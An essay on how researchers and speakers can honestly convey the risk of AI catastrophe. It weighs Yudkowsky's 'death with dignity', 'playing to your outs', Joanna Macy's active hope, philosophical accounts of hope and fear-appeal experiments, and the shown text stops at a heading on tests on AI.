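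So the answer about the date was false. Irony is not lying when the audience can recognise it, and LessWrong regulars who had heard Yudkowsky talk this way for months mostly could. Ladish had heard him say nearly all of it on other days of the year. But the answer was meant to give a way out to readers who would take it at face value. Elsewhere in the post Yudkowsky refuses to lie to keep people's spirits up, but here he lets the most anxious readers believe something he thinks is untrue. Some apparently did believe it. A commenter on Bloom's *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* (2022) stated flatly that Yudkowsky's post was mostly an April Fool's joke.

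The title jokingly presented death with dignity as MIRI's new strategy, so Bensinger had to explain that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and did not require its researchers to think in these terms. Not all of them shared Yudkowsky's despair. When Bensinger had surveyed them about a year earlier, only five replied, and they put the chance of things going badly at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Three of the five therefore saw at least a 30% chance of things going well, which is very different from calling survival unattainable.

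### Playing to your outs

In the card game Magic: The Gathering, a player who is far behind will usually lose if she only tries to limit the damage. She does better to work out which cards, called "outs", could still win her the game, however unlikely she is to draw them, and to play so that she can use them if they come. Ladish thinks people who expect an AI catastrophe should see themselves as players in this position. He considers the strategy identical to Yudkowsky's and wants to change only the attitude. "Dying with dignity" made him picture a patient at peace with death, while "playing to your outs" made him picture someone alert who knows she will probably lose and keeps looking for a way to win.

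Ladish had some evidence that the attitude matters. One leading alignment researcher had told him that Yudkowsky's constant talk of plans failing had hurt their motivation. Ladish said he didn't know how large the effect was and was confident only that the dignity framing was bad for him personally.

Joe Collman, who later agreed with most of Leahy and Alfour's essay, gave the main reply to Ladish. He argued that a Magic player knows what is in her deck, whereas nobody knows what could save humanity from AI. A person who plays to the outs she can think of may ruin others she never noticed. For example, a group that sees delay as the only hope might sabotage a laboratory, and so destroy the trust that a treaty would have needed. Collman expected Ladish's essay to push most readers in a good direction, but he worried that a few people with a dangerous plan could do great harm.

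Ladish conceded he didn't know of any outs. He was working on things that outs might require, and thought anyone without an out should start by looking for one. Another reader answered that if the advice amounts to learning more about the game, people should drop the slogan. A third thought the most promising plans were more like tidying up a program when you don't know where the bugs are, because such work helps in many possible futures, and that "dignity" describes it better than "outs".

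Students who hear an expert call AI risk "solvable" may suppose that she knows roughly what the solution looks like. An expert in Ladish's position could instead say, "We're still looking for a way to solve this, and you can help look."

Some people may need both attitudes. One commenter went through a period of mourning and acceptance in 2017 and considered it important, but he didn't want to be in that frame of mind during his daily tasks. While doing them, he preferred to think about "outs", the remaining ways to succeed.

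### Mood and the odds

Yudkowsky and Ladish both try to describe the goal in a way that a worried person can bear. Soares (So8res on these forums) earlier proposed, about ten years ago, keeping the goal as it is and no longer tying one's mood to the odds of success.

Soares wrote that many people have an internal "grim-o-meter" which they dutifully keep in line with the state of the world. Similarly, a film detective searching for a kidnapped child grows grimmer as the danger to the child grows. That may work when one child is in danger, but the grim-o-meter has perhaps twelve settings, and the world contains billions of people. Anyone who set it accurately would leave it at maximum for life. Soares thinks grimness is useful for buckling down when work gets hard, and that the rest of the time you can face the bad things in the world and then go on a picnic.

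If Soares is right, a cheerful speaker can be a sincere pessimist. But students can't see her estimate, and they may take her cheerfulness as evidence of it. He has also argued that audiences pick up on a speaker's shame, and they presumably pick up on cheerfulness too. A speaker who stays cheerful despite a grim estimate therefore has more reason than a gloomy one to state the odds in words.

Soares doesn't say much about how to detach one's mood, and some ways are worse than others. In his 2022 guide, Bloom told people to find whatever worked for them, provided it kept them in touch with reality. In his stricter 2025 guide, he allows people to change how they feel about doom by making their beliefs truer or by changing the world. He rules out believing something false, and directing one's attention in ways that make one worse at dealing with the cause of the feeling.

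Attention is the difficult case. Bloom thinks keeping a gratitude journal is fine because it adds good things to one's view without hiding the bad ones. Drugs and addictive video games are usually ways to avoid thinking about the bad ones. He thinks a person who knows about the danger but never thinks about it is hardly better off than one who doesn't believe in it. He recommends accepting the feelings that remain and getting on with life, which in his case includes good meals, music and a small daughter.

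We can apply the same test to a lecture. The researcher makes her students' beliefs more accurate if she calms them by telling them about real progress. But if she does it by changing the subject whenever somebody looks upset, they may leave less able to deal with the danger.

Bloom notices that people can also deceive themselves into pessimism. Uncertainty is hard to bear, and he is tempted to raise his estimate of the chance of doom so that he can feel he knows where he stands. Bad news also disappoints people less once they have given up hope. An estimate of 95% may therefore comfort one person as much as 5% comforts another, so a bleak estimate isn't necessarily an honest one.

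One commenter thought Bloom's practice looked like obsessive-compulsive disorder, with mental rituals to keep his belief in doom high for as many hours a day as possible. The commenter suggested that Bloom privately spend a few minutes making the best case that the risk is close to zero. Arguing against one's own estimate seems a good exercise for anyone with a firm one, whether high or low.

### From 2022 to the end of 2025

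Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had become a pessimist suddenly. According to Bensinger, Soares was quoted in 2014 as seeing only a 5% chance that people would program sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. His estimate of success rose into double digits after a conference in Puerto Rico, where important people in AI seemed cooperative and well informed, but it later fell again.

In 2022, Yudkowsky mainly lacked a remedy he believed in. He wrote that getting people to listen was not the main problem, because even if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. By 2024, MIRI was demanding a worldwide shutdown, which would stop Facebook too. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same demand. The "if" in its title makes the outcome conditional, as the 2022 post did not, and its closing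 chapter is called "Where There's Life, There's Hope". Yudkowsky and Soares could have this hope even if they put the chance of survival at 5%, but it is now a hope of surviving and not only of losing in a better way.

In late 2025, Yudkowsky was still pessimistic. *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* describes the end of the world as approaching "along its default course", but with little of the earlier lament. The essay is about how he stays sane, which is partly that he simply decided to. When journalists ask how he is coping, he usually tells them that he has a great distaste for drama and remembers that it's not about him. He finds characters who go mad as the world ends clichéd, and he refuses to act like one. He thinks people who dwell on their own anguish are making the end of the world about themselves.

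He doubts that many people could copy these methods. He calls sanity a "skill issue", meaning that the problem can be solved even if the person who has it does not yet know how.

Yudkowsky still refuses to adopt beliefs for their usefulness. On some mornings he gets out of bed by picturing himself getting up. The picture feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan. He does not tell himself that he is more likely to get up than experience suggests, even though believing it might make it true.

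A reader asked him whether he was still working for a good outcome or had given up, since people need to know what to do as well as how to cope emotionally. The question is fair, because someone could follow the essay's advice whether their chance of survival was 1% or 60%.

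## Active hope as a commitment rather than a forecast

Yudkowsky's reader wanted to know what to do when the odds look terrible. Joanna Macy, a scholar of Buddhism who taught activists for decades, answered people in despair about other disasters with the idea of active hope, which means committing to an outcome whatever its odds. If the idea is sound, the researcher can speak hopefully to her students without forecasting anything.

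During the Cold War, Macy noticed that many people coped with the threat of nuclear war by refusing to feel anything about it, which she called psychic numbing, according to the environmental news site Mongabay. She brought people together to say aloud what frightened, grieved or angered them, instead of giving them more data. These exercises grew into a workshop programme called the Work That Reconnects. She later turned to climate change, and others have run the workshops since she retired. She died in July 2025, aged 96.

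Macy and Chris Johnstone, a coach for the workshops, published *Active Hope* in 2012. On the book's website, they give "hope" two meanings, expecting a good outcome and wanting one, and build on the second. Anyone who has to expect success before acting will do nothing when the chances look poor. A person's hope is passive if she wants an outcome but waits for somebody else to bring it about, and it becomes active when she takes part.

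The practice has three steps. People take in a clear view of reality, identify what they hope for, and act to move themselves or the situation in that direction. Macy and Johnstone compare it to tai chi or gardening, and say it "doesn't require our optimism". The researcher could practise it by admitting that AI may kill everyone, deciding that she wants humanity to come through safely, and working on ways to detect deception in AI systems. She could do all of this without raising her 60% estimate.

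Macy and Johnstone wrote about active hope with nuclear war and the climate in mind. The phrase appears in the title of a podcast episode about AI, *How to Stop an AI Apocalypse: Nate Soares on Superintelligence and Active Hope*. But the episode's notice describes Soares's warnings about AI and doesn't explain active hope, so it doesn't help much in applying the idea to AI.

### Why grief comes before action

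In the workshops, people begin with gratitude, then voice their pain for the world, and only then turn to action. Johnstone and Macy explain the order in the 2022 edition of their book. People fear what will happen if society carries on as it is, and they also fear how bad they will feel if they admit it. The second fear keeps them quiet, and their silence encourages others to do the same.

Johnstone and Macy compare distress to feeling cold, which prompts a person to put on a jacket. Distress about the world is likewise a signal that something needs correcting, and people won't correct it if they suppress the feeling. More facts may not help, because a person can know a fact without taking it in. Someone with a fatal diagnosis may repeat it accurately and go on as if nothing had changed. Johnstone and Macy think people have to "digest" bad news and can start by hearing themselves say what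 they already know.

Johnstone and Macy report, from watching their own workshops, that people who do this become more determined to act. But those people had chosen to come and talk about their feelings, and students who turned up for a lecture on AI might react differently. The comparison with grief also fits an extinct species better than a catastrophe that may never happen. A student who mourns humanity as though it were already dead is treating the catastrophe as certain, when the researcher gave it a 40% chance.

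*AI Apocalypse and the Buddha*, a post about AI risk, similarly asks readers to briefly stop hoping for a way out and feel the possibility of extinction in their bodies. It asks them not to escape that feeling by calculating the odds, or by getting a job in AI safety so that they can say they are doing something.

Because the steps come in this order, active hope is a poor excuse for hiding bad news. If the researcher offers her students hope so that they won't have to think about the danger, she has skipped the first step.

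### What a speaker who recommends it asserts

The advice to "choose the future you want and work for it" can mislead people even though it is neither true nor false. A man who asks passers-by to help push his car implies that the car can move. If he knows the wheel is clamped, he has deceived them, although he only made a request.

Someone who recommends active hope implies that a good outcome is possible and that the listener can help bring it about. She doesn't imply that success is likely, that anyone has a plan, or that the listener's help will decide the outcome. If she privately thought catastrophe was certain, she could not honestly urge the listener to hope for survival.

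"You can help solve it" is a stronger claim. Macy and Johnstone let people choose what they will bring about, "act for, or express", so a student could practise active hope by joining a march that she expects to change nothing. The researcher is telling her students that their work can contribute to a solution, and she needs grounds for that even if she calls it hope.

Some philosophers would say that even hope needs reasons. In *Hope and Reasons*, Moellendorf argues that people may hope only if they have adequate reasons for it. *Is There a Problem with False Hope?*, an article about medicine, defines hope as false if the available evidence and knowledge cannot justify it. On views like these, a speaker who tells an audience to hope also vouches that there are adequate reasons for hope. The researcher can probably do this with her 60%, but it would be harder for a speaker who puts survival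 at 1% and cannot describe any way it might happen.

### Acting on a small chance

In *How We Hope* (2013), the philosopher Adrienne Martin explains how someone can act on a hope without overestimating the odds. Her main example, as Erica Stonestreet describes it in a review, is two patients with advanced cancer, Alan and Bess. Both badly want to live, and after standard treatment fails, both join a trial of a drug that they know has a 1% chance of helping them. Alan says he joined to help future patients, while Bess says she joined for the 1% chance.

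Martin thinks Bess hopes more than Alan does, although their odds and desires are the same. Bess treats the 1% chance as good enough for her desire for a cure to count as a reason to make plans, daydream and keep her spirits up. But her estimate must still fit the evidence. If she told herself the chance was 30%, she would be irrational on Martin's account too.

Martin's account supports the claim that active hope makes no prediction, but it also shows a weakness in Macy and Johnstone's advice. They tell people to focus on their intention "rather than weighing our chances". Martin's hopeful person asks what her chances justify, given everything else she cares about. A 1% chance of success might justify joining a clinical trial but not selling the family home to pay for it. A student might change her degree for a cause with a 60% chance of success but only sign a petition for one with a 0.01%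 chance. She can't choose sensibly if the speaker has withheld the odds from her.

The philosopher Luc Bovens (2021), in the chapter *Hope*, argues that hope requires imagination as well as desire and belief. A fan may want Lana Del Rey to play in her town and think it might happen, but in his view she isn't hoping for it unless she spends some time picturing the concert. Bovens says this imagining gives people respite and resolve, and leads them to look for ways to get what they want.

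It also makes wishful thinking harder to resist. Bovens suggests that people confuse what they have pictured with what is real. They also learn that hope sometimes improves their chances, as when someone jumps a creek, and then carry this over to things that hope can't affect, such as the weather for Sunday's picnic. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes an objection to his definition, which is that a despairing person can picture the outcome too. The warning about wishful thinking holds either way.)

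So people can start with a hope that contains no prediction and end up making one. A student who spends an evening picturing humanity safe in 2100 may come to think that outcome more likely than she did that morning, though the researcher never said it was.

### Acting as if the chance were better

Pettit's account of hope in *Hope and Its Place in Mind* (2004) comes closest to pretence. He thinks a person who hopes in the full sense acts as if the outcome she wants were going to happen or had a good chance of happening, whether or not she believes it.

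Pettit compares hope to a common piece of advice about building work. A homeowner who has agreed on a price of $100,000 should plan as if the work will cost $110,000. He may still believe the builder's figure, but he sets that belief aside when he chooses his furniture, so that an overrun won't hurt him. Hopeful people also set a belief aside, Pettit says, but they do it to avoid losing heart. Many people find a 10% chance so depressing that they hardly try, which makes the chance even smaller. If they act as if it were better, they "can give success the 10 percent chance it really has". They also stay steady when the evidence shifts from week to week.

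Pettit admits that this involves "an element of make-believe", but he denies that it is self-deception. The homeowner can tell anyone who asks that he expects to pay $100,000 and is planning for more. A hopeful person can also say, "I think the chance is 10%, and I work as if it were better." She has resolved to act a certain way, which is different from believing the odds are better. This is a good defence for anyone who will state her real odds, but it wouldn't cover someone who let people infer them from the way she works.

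Martin doubts that most hopeful people are pretending. In her view, they accept the odds as they are and think them good enough to justify trying, as Bess does. This seems to describe ordinary hope better than Pettit's account does, and it would be easier to explain to a hall of students. Pettit's account may still fit people who can't work hard on a plan unless they feel it will probably succeed.

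Acting as if things will go well can also be more dangerous than the homeowner's caution. If the builder keeps to his price, the homeowner has only bought cheaper curtains than he needed to. An engineer who acts as if her safety method will work may put in longer hours, which is fine, but a company that acts as if it will work may release a dangerous model.

Pettit also allows a hopeful person to refuse to hear the evidence when her hope is fragile. A patient can reasonably ask her doctor not to recite the survival figures. But that is the patient's choice, and a lecturer who leaves out the odds makes it for her students without being asked. Leaving out the odds is also hard to reconcile with Macy and Johnstone's first step, in which people take in a clear view of reality.

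Pettit thinks groups need this sort of hope too. Their members agree to act as if everyone will contribute and the effort will succeed, and they all know they are doing this. A rowing coach who shouts "We're winning today!" doesn't deceive a crew who know the other boat is faster. Similarly, the researcher could say "We're going to solve this" to colleagues who know her estimate without deceiving them. But students who don't know it would reasonably take the same words as an expert's opinion.

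### What the listeners hear

The main objection to active hope is that the audience may mistake the commitment for a forecast. Many people take "there is hope" to mean that the odds are decent. A family who hears it from a surgeon will probably not think he means one chance in a hundred. Macy and Johnstone themselves give likelihood as one of the word's two meanings, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that psychologists have often included a minimum probability in their definitions of hope.

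Other people make the opposite mistake. Andrew Chignell, a philosopher who studies hope, says some people think of it as "a kind of Pollyanna-ish thing". They may dismiss someone who expresses hope as naive, even if she privately thinks the odds are bad.

Suppose the researcher drops "solvable" and gives her students only the commitment: "I want us to get through this safely. I've chosen to work for that, and I'd like you to join me." She is no longer making a forecast, and someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or at 95% could say the same thing. If students took it to mean that the speaker thought the odds were decent, they would be right about the speaker at 5%, roughly right about the researcher, who puts the chance at 40%, and badly wrong about the speaker at 95%.

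Or she could state her 40% first, as Leahy and Alfour would want, and then say, "I'm working to prevent a catastrophe, and I'd still be doing that if I thought the chance of one was 90%. I'd like you to join me." This answers the objection, because students no longer have to guess her estimate from her tone. But she is now also making a claim about herself, which she should make only if she really would keep working at 90%.

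### Macy's doubts about the word

Macy herself had reservations about the word "hope". In *The H-Word*, a podcast conversation with her friend Jessica Serrante, a climate activist, she complained that Americans consider hope so basic that they see a person without it as lacking moral commitment. Serrante had spent years trying to make herself believe in the "Great Turning", Macy's name for a shift to a society that sustains life. Macy compared this to whistling past a cemetery out of fear, and Serrante concluded that she had been lying to herself. If the researcher tells her students that they ought to feel hopeful, those who don't may start hiding their lack of hope, as Serrante did.

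Macy suggested that hoping could mean realising that "we don't know enough to be confident that it's a lost cause". She thought seeing even a 1% possibility was enough. This is a fair reply to someone who is certain of doom, but it doesn't answer someone who puts the chance of doom at 95%, because that person already accepts that the outcome is uncertain, and the uncertainty doesn't improve the odds.

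Macy also told Serrante that the Great Turning was already happening all around them. That is a claim about the world that people can dispute. A speaker on AI makes the same kind of claim when she says that researchers are already making progress, so she should be ready to say what the progress is.

When Serrante asked about hope, Macy often talked about courage instead. She said people will go on fighting for a lost cause out of devotion to life, and that this devotion doesn't depend on having even a small chance of making a difference. She differs here from Yudkowsky, who measures dignity by how much an effort improves the odds. A speaker who asks for courage is also less likely to sound optimistic, because people seldom hear a call for bravery as good news.

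### When to stop

If people commit to an outcome whatever its odds, they may keep going for too long. Bovens gives the examples of someone who stays with a partner in the hope that he will quit drinking, and someone who hopes that a blotch on her skin is harmless and doesn't get it checked. Macy said that for her, giving up because nobody can know the outcome would be a kind of sloth. But people also give up because they have found a better use for their time.

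Macy and Johnstone could reply that active hope commits a person to an outcome or a direction, and lets her change projects. A student might spend three years on a training method and then learn that it fails on larger models. If she returns to the first step and looks at reality again, she can drop the method and work on a treaty. Pettit's version makes this harder because it keeps her steady by stopping her from reacting to every piece of bad news, so she may mistake the news that should make her stop for an ordinary setback.

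The student can't use active hope to decide whether to work on AI or on malaria. Bovens thinks hope is useful because it gives people the courage to take good gambles, such as a coin toss that pays $200 for heads and costs $100 for tails. He also thinks fear is useful because it keeps them out of bad ones. To tell a good gamble from a bad one, the student needs to know the odds and the stakes. Moellendorf adds that hope may be good but is hardly ever a duty, so a student who hears the 40%, thinks about it and decides to become a nurse has done nothing wrong.

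## Stressing what people can do, and whether it moves them

A student who hears the researcher's 40% may think it over and become a nurse, or she may stop listening because the number frightens her and nobody has told her what to do about it. Communicators who stress what people can do worry about the second reaction. They think a speaker on AI should follow a warning with practical steps, as a doctor who tells a patient that her blood pressure may kill her normally goes on to discuss medication and eating less salt.

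In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described how people fend off a frightening message, as *Appeal to fear in health care* recounts. Some stop paying attention. Others turn on the speaker and reject her arguments, or forget what she said, lose interest and play down the danger. At a lecture on AI risk, one student might look at his phone, another might suspect the lecturer's motives, and a third might remember little of it the next morning.

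Leaving out the remedy can also mislead people. A safety officer who describes how a fire would spread through the building but never mentions the exits leaves her listeners with a gloomier picture than her own. If the researcher knows of useful things the students could do, she ought to mention them for the same reason she ought to give the odds.

### A film for frightened people

The documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which reached American cinemas in March 2026, first frightens its audience and then offers some hope. Daniel Roher, who directed it with Charlie Tyrell, was about to become a father, and in the film he asks experts whether starting a family now was a mistake. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, tells him that some friends who work on AI risk think their children "won't see high school".

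An apocaloptimist accepts that AI may do terrible harm but thinks people can still shape how it develops. According to Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future*, Roher argues that AGI isn't inevitable and that the public can push back. The review's own examples of pushback are the hostile response to Nvidia's DLSS 5 graphics software, Microsoft's plan to pull back some AI features in Windows 11, and OpenAI's closure of its video generator Sora, although it says Sora may simply have cost too much.

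These examples suggest that customers can make a company change a product, but they are much weaker evidence that customers can prevent a catastrophe. Microsoft loses little by removing an unpopular feature from Windows, and doing so wouldn't stop anyone from training a more powerful model.

In *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, Tallerico (2026) liked the film because it was meant more to start a conversation than to draw conclusions. He says it ends in uncertainty, with the message that people can raise the odds of a good outcome only by talking about all of it. He complained that it barely covers who would get the AI tutors and doctors that the optimists promise.

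Screen Daily (2026) called the film "toothless". Partway through, Roher's wife worries that he has become too depressed, and the film brings in more optimistic people, such as Guillaume Verdon, founder of the AI start-up Extropic. They promise a world without poverty, disease or global warming. Roher seems relieved, but the reviewer found his relief unconvincing.

This criticism points to a real problem with hopeful messages. Frightened people may feel better because they learn of something they can do, or because someone tells them that the danger is small and the benefits enormous. Verdon offers the second kind of comfort, and if he is wrong, viewers will leave calmer but worse informed. The film's closing appeal does give them something to do, but it only asks them to talk, and although that is easy, it is hard to see how it would help anyone survive.

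### Hope that comes from an estimate

In 2023, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, defended a more careful kind of hope that he called "success without dignity", in reply to Yudkowsky. He put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the field of AI safety stopped growing and had no more surprising insights.

He explained how this might happen. The first AI systems with roughly human abilities might be easy to align, especially if companies took simple precautions, such as training some AIs to find faults in others and attacking their own systems to expose bad behaviour. Safe systems might then greatly outnumber dangerous ones. People could use them to do alignment research, or to demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments imposed strict standards.

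Karnofsky also listed ways this could fail. For instance, AI might improve so quickly that nobody has time to use the help, or a few dangerous systems might do more damage than many safe ones could prevent. He thought each of these objections was plausible but less than 50% likely to be right. He expected society to handle AI badly and leave many good measures undone, but he didn't think this guaranteed a disaster.

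He said he didn't want anyone to relax. If humanity might get through with bad plans and some luck, its odds are near the steep middle of the S-shaped curve, where each improvement helps most. He urges people to help because he thinks the odds are in that range, and he would have to stop urging them if he came to believe that the outcome was settled either way.

When a hope comes with a reason, readers can also check the reason and adjust their hope if the facts change, which they couldn't do with a bare "This is solvable." Karnofsky was encouraged that the best models of the time had received only a tiny amount of reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding it for good results, and he guessed that this would change for the worse. AI companies now use a great deal of it, so a reader who was hopeful for that reason should be a little less hopeful.

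### Witte's model

The usual theoretical support for stressing efficacy is the extended parallel process model, which the communication scholar Kim Witte proposed in 1992. It describes how people respond to fear appeals, messages meant to change behaviour by describing a threat. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* calls it one of the most widely applied theories of fear appeals.

A listener first judges the threat. *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* describes this judgment as covering severity (how bad the harm would be) and susceptibility (how likely it is to happen to her). If she thinks the threat is trivial or remote, she gives the message no further thought. Someone who lives in Singapore, for example, can soon forget even a gruesome talk about frostbite because she is unlikely to get it.

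If the threat does frighten her, she considers whether the recommended response would work (response efficacy) and whether she could carry it out (self-efficacy). A smoker may be sure that quitting would protect his lungs but equally sure that he will never manage it.

If she thinks the response works and that she can do it, she tries to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. Otherwise she is still frightened but sees no way to reduce the danger, so she tries to control her fear. She may avoid the subject, get angry with the experts, or tell herself that they exaggerate.

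If a speaker doesn't say whether people's actions can help, listeners have to judge that from past experience and what they already believe. Most students have no experience of preventing a technological disaster, so those who hear only "40%" may well assume that they can do nothing.

The researcher's sentence is about efficacy. "This is solvable" means that some response would work, though it doesn't name one, and "you can help solve it" means that the students can contribute. But the sentence doesn't establish a threat. According to the model, a student who arrives unworried has no reason to think about efficacy. He might even take "solvable" to mean that the experts have the problem under control, and end up with what Macy and Johnstone call passive hope.

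### What the experiments found

Researchers have tested fear appeals for decades, mostly with messages about health. They usually report the result as d, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. If d is 0.29, the average person who got the frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the people who didn't.

That is the overall figure in the largest of the reviews, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), which covers 127 articles and 27,372 people. The figure averages effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) was much stricter. It included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and then measured what people did, and found just six. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) separated response efficacy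 from self-efficacy, using 84 manuscripts and 19,736 people.

| Review | Comparison | Number of samples | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Frightening message against a milder one or none | 248 | 0.29 |
| | The same, when the message included an efficacy statement | 92 | 0.43 |
| | The same, when it didn't | 154 | 0.21 |
| | High fear against moderate fear | 21 | −0.05 |
| Peters, Ruiter and Kok | Effect of threat when efficacy was high | 6 studies | 0.31 |
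| | Effect of efficacy when threat was high | 6 studies | 0.71 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | Frightening message that said the response works | 81 | 0.35 |
| | Frightening message silent on whether it works | 60 | 0.18 |

Tannenbaum and colleagues tested the claim that a warning without a remedy makes matters worse, and found no sign of it. Frightening messages without an efficacy statement still moved people slightly in the right direction. Messages with one did better, but this comparison is between different experiments, which may also have differed in other ways.

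Peters, Ruiter and Kok found that threat had an effect only when efficacy was high in the six studies they selected, so frightening people who saw no remedy had no detectable effect. They blame the conflicting results of other research on poor methods. The studies they selected have cleaner methods, but six is not many. The dispute continued in 2018, when Kok and several colleagues again criticised fear appeals and drew at least seven published comments, according to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*. The same article reports that the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks they don't work.

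Both sides find that a warning does more good when it comes with a remedy. But Peters, Ruiter and Kok also found that efficacy had an effect only when threat was high, which matters more for a hopeful speaker. If the researcher leaves out the danger to spare her students, she may also make "you can help" less persuasive.

Tannenbaum and colleagues found no clear difference in effect between high and moderate fear, although the range of uncertainty was wide, from −0.34 to 0.24. She therefore doesn't need to describe humanity's last hours in lurid detail, but nothing here suggests that the students will stop listening if she calmly says "40%". The evidence supports giving them something to do as well as the number, and gives her no reason to leave the number out.

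Results vary a great deal between single experiments. Smalec and Klingle's study of messages about bulimia fits Witte's model almost perfectly. The frightening version changed behaviour in the wrong direction when the message said that getting help would be hard (d = −0.60), and worked very well when it said that getting help would be easy (d = 1.40). In Wurtele and Maddux's study of exercise, by contrast, fear raised people's intentions most when they had heard nothing about efficacy (d = 1.42), and had no positive effect when the message assured them only that they could manage the exercise (d = −0.11). Both studies were small, with 22 people in each comparison in the first and 40 in the second.

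### Which half of the sentence matters

The researcher tells her students both that the problem is solvable and that they can help. In the experiments Bigsby and Albarracín collected, telling people that the response works clearly made a frightening message more effective, but telling them that they were able to carry it out had no detectable added effect. In the experiments that deliberately varied efficacy, messages that made both claims (0.81) did about as well as messages that said only that the response works (0.73).

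This doesn't show that self-efficacy is useless. Only one of the 84 manuscripts, the one on exercise, varied it separately. Most of the messages also recommended something fairly simple, and people may not need anyone to tell them they can use a condom or get an injection. A first-year student who doubts she could ever do AI research might benefit much more from hearing that she can.

A speaker who isn't sure that anything will work might fear that admitting it would ruin her message. Bigsby and Albarracín found 17 comparisons in which the frightening message cast doubt on the recommended response. They did not detect that these messages did any worse than messages that didn't mention whether the response worked. Few researchers have tested this, probably because it seems unethical to tell people that a good remedy is useless. The evidence is therefore thin, but it doesn't support the speaker's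 fear.

Smerecnik and Ruiter's experiment on HIV shows how much emphasis can matter. One message said that people could prevent infection by using a condom, and another said that they could become infected even while using one. Both statements are true. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' figures, frightening people raised their intentions when the message stressed protection (0.76) but not when it stressed failure (−0.19), with 30 people in each comparison. A health worker who knew both facts would have good reason to stress the first, because condoms usually do protect people, but the researcher doesn't know how often the work she recommends will succeed.

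Listeners who already know the danger may need less of a warning. In a study by Nabi and colleagues that Bigsby and Albarracín describe, men who thought they knew the subject well responded better to a message about efficacy alone than to one that was also meant to frighten them. Women who thought the same responded about equally to both. An audience of computer science students who have read about AI risk for years might resemble those men. If so, the researcher could spend most of her hour on what to do, though she would still need to tell them her estimate.

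### From intentions to actions

Getting people to say they will do something is much easier than getting them to do it. In about four fifths of the samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues, researchers measured the message's effect on the same day people received it. A student who says at the end of a lecture that she will work on AI safety would count as a success in most of this research, even if she has forgotten about it a few days later.

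Messages that stressed only how severe the harm would be improved attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour was uncertain, with a range from −0.08 to 0.42. Messages that also stressed the listener's own risk changed behaviour. Talk of extinction stresses severity about as strongly as possible, but students may not feel personally at risk, because a danger to everyone can seem impersonal.

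Vaccination should be an easy case, because it takes a few minutes and works. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. But only one of the studies measured behaviour. In that study, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus, with or without a frightening part, and found no difference in how many got the vaccine.

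Climate change is a closer comparison with AI, since one person can't remove the danger alone. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A control group read a passage from a literary text. Everyone then answered questions about climate beliefs and policies, and said whether they would share a fact about meat, dairy and carbon emissions on social media. Finally, they could do the tedious work of picking out certain numbers on up to eight pages, and the researchers paid to plant a tree for each page completed.

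The interventions barely changed opinions. Making climate change feel closer in place and time raised belief the most, by 2.3%, and writing a letter to somebody in a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6%. Most participants already believed in climate change, so there wasn't much room for improvement. Making people feel bad about climate change had the largest effect in the study, raising their willingness to share the post by 12.1%.

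But none of the interventions made people plant more trees. The one that made them feel bad seems to have made them plant fewer, and so does one that invited them to work together. *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations* also reports that "work together" messages increased sharing but reduced tree planting. It notes that similar messages had often changed behaviour in American samples, so people should be careful about borrowing a slogan from one successful study.

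The length of the interventions may partly explain the drop in tree planting. Those that reduced it also took longest, and people who had spent more time on them may have had less patience left for the pages of numbers. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five interventions did increase tree planting, including one that described the scientific consensus. The five didn't include the frightening intervention or one about effective collective action, which, judging by its name, came closest to "This is solvable, and you can help solve it."

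A later study, *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, measured how much effort people would make for the climate. Messages that made climate change feel closer consistently increased effort, as did messages that challenged people's tendency to defend the existing order. There was also some evidence in favour of a "doom and gloom" message. The 63-country experiment was less favourable to such messages, so it remains uncertain whether frightening people gets them to make more effort, though it does seem to get them to post online.

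The researcher presumably wants more from her students than a post, and probably more than ten minutes of tedious work. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages had about twice the effect when they recommended something people do once (0.43) as when they recommended something people must keep doing (0.21). A career is something people must keep doing, unlike signing a petition.

### Whether it comforts anyone

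A speaker may stress what people can do because she wants to spare them distress, whether or not it makes them act. She can learn little from the experiments about whether it spares them distress. Of the 248 samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues, 71 included a measure of fear, usually to check that the frightening message had frightened people. The average effect on fear was d = 1.00, so these messages scared people much more than they moved them, but the figures don't show whether anyone was still scared a month later. The 63-country experiment didn't include distress among its four outcomes.

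Witte's model suggests that a remedy should help, since people who believe they can control the danger have less need to fight the fear. That is plausible for someone who gets a tetanus shot and can then stop thinking about tetanus for years. But a student who joins the effort to make AI safe will think about AI more, and she may feel partly responsible for the survival of humanity. Having a task will help some people sleep and keep others awake wondering whether they should have taken the harder job.

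Anyone who cares about the students' wellbeing should also worry about those least able to act. *Going with the Grain of Cognition* warns that defensive reactions may be most common among the people most at risk, and that a frightening message is more likely to backfire with people who feel unable to follow its advice. Telling students "You can help solve it" may cheer up a talented programmer but depress someone who has just failed statistics.

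### Tests on AI

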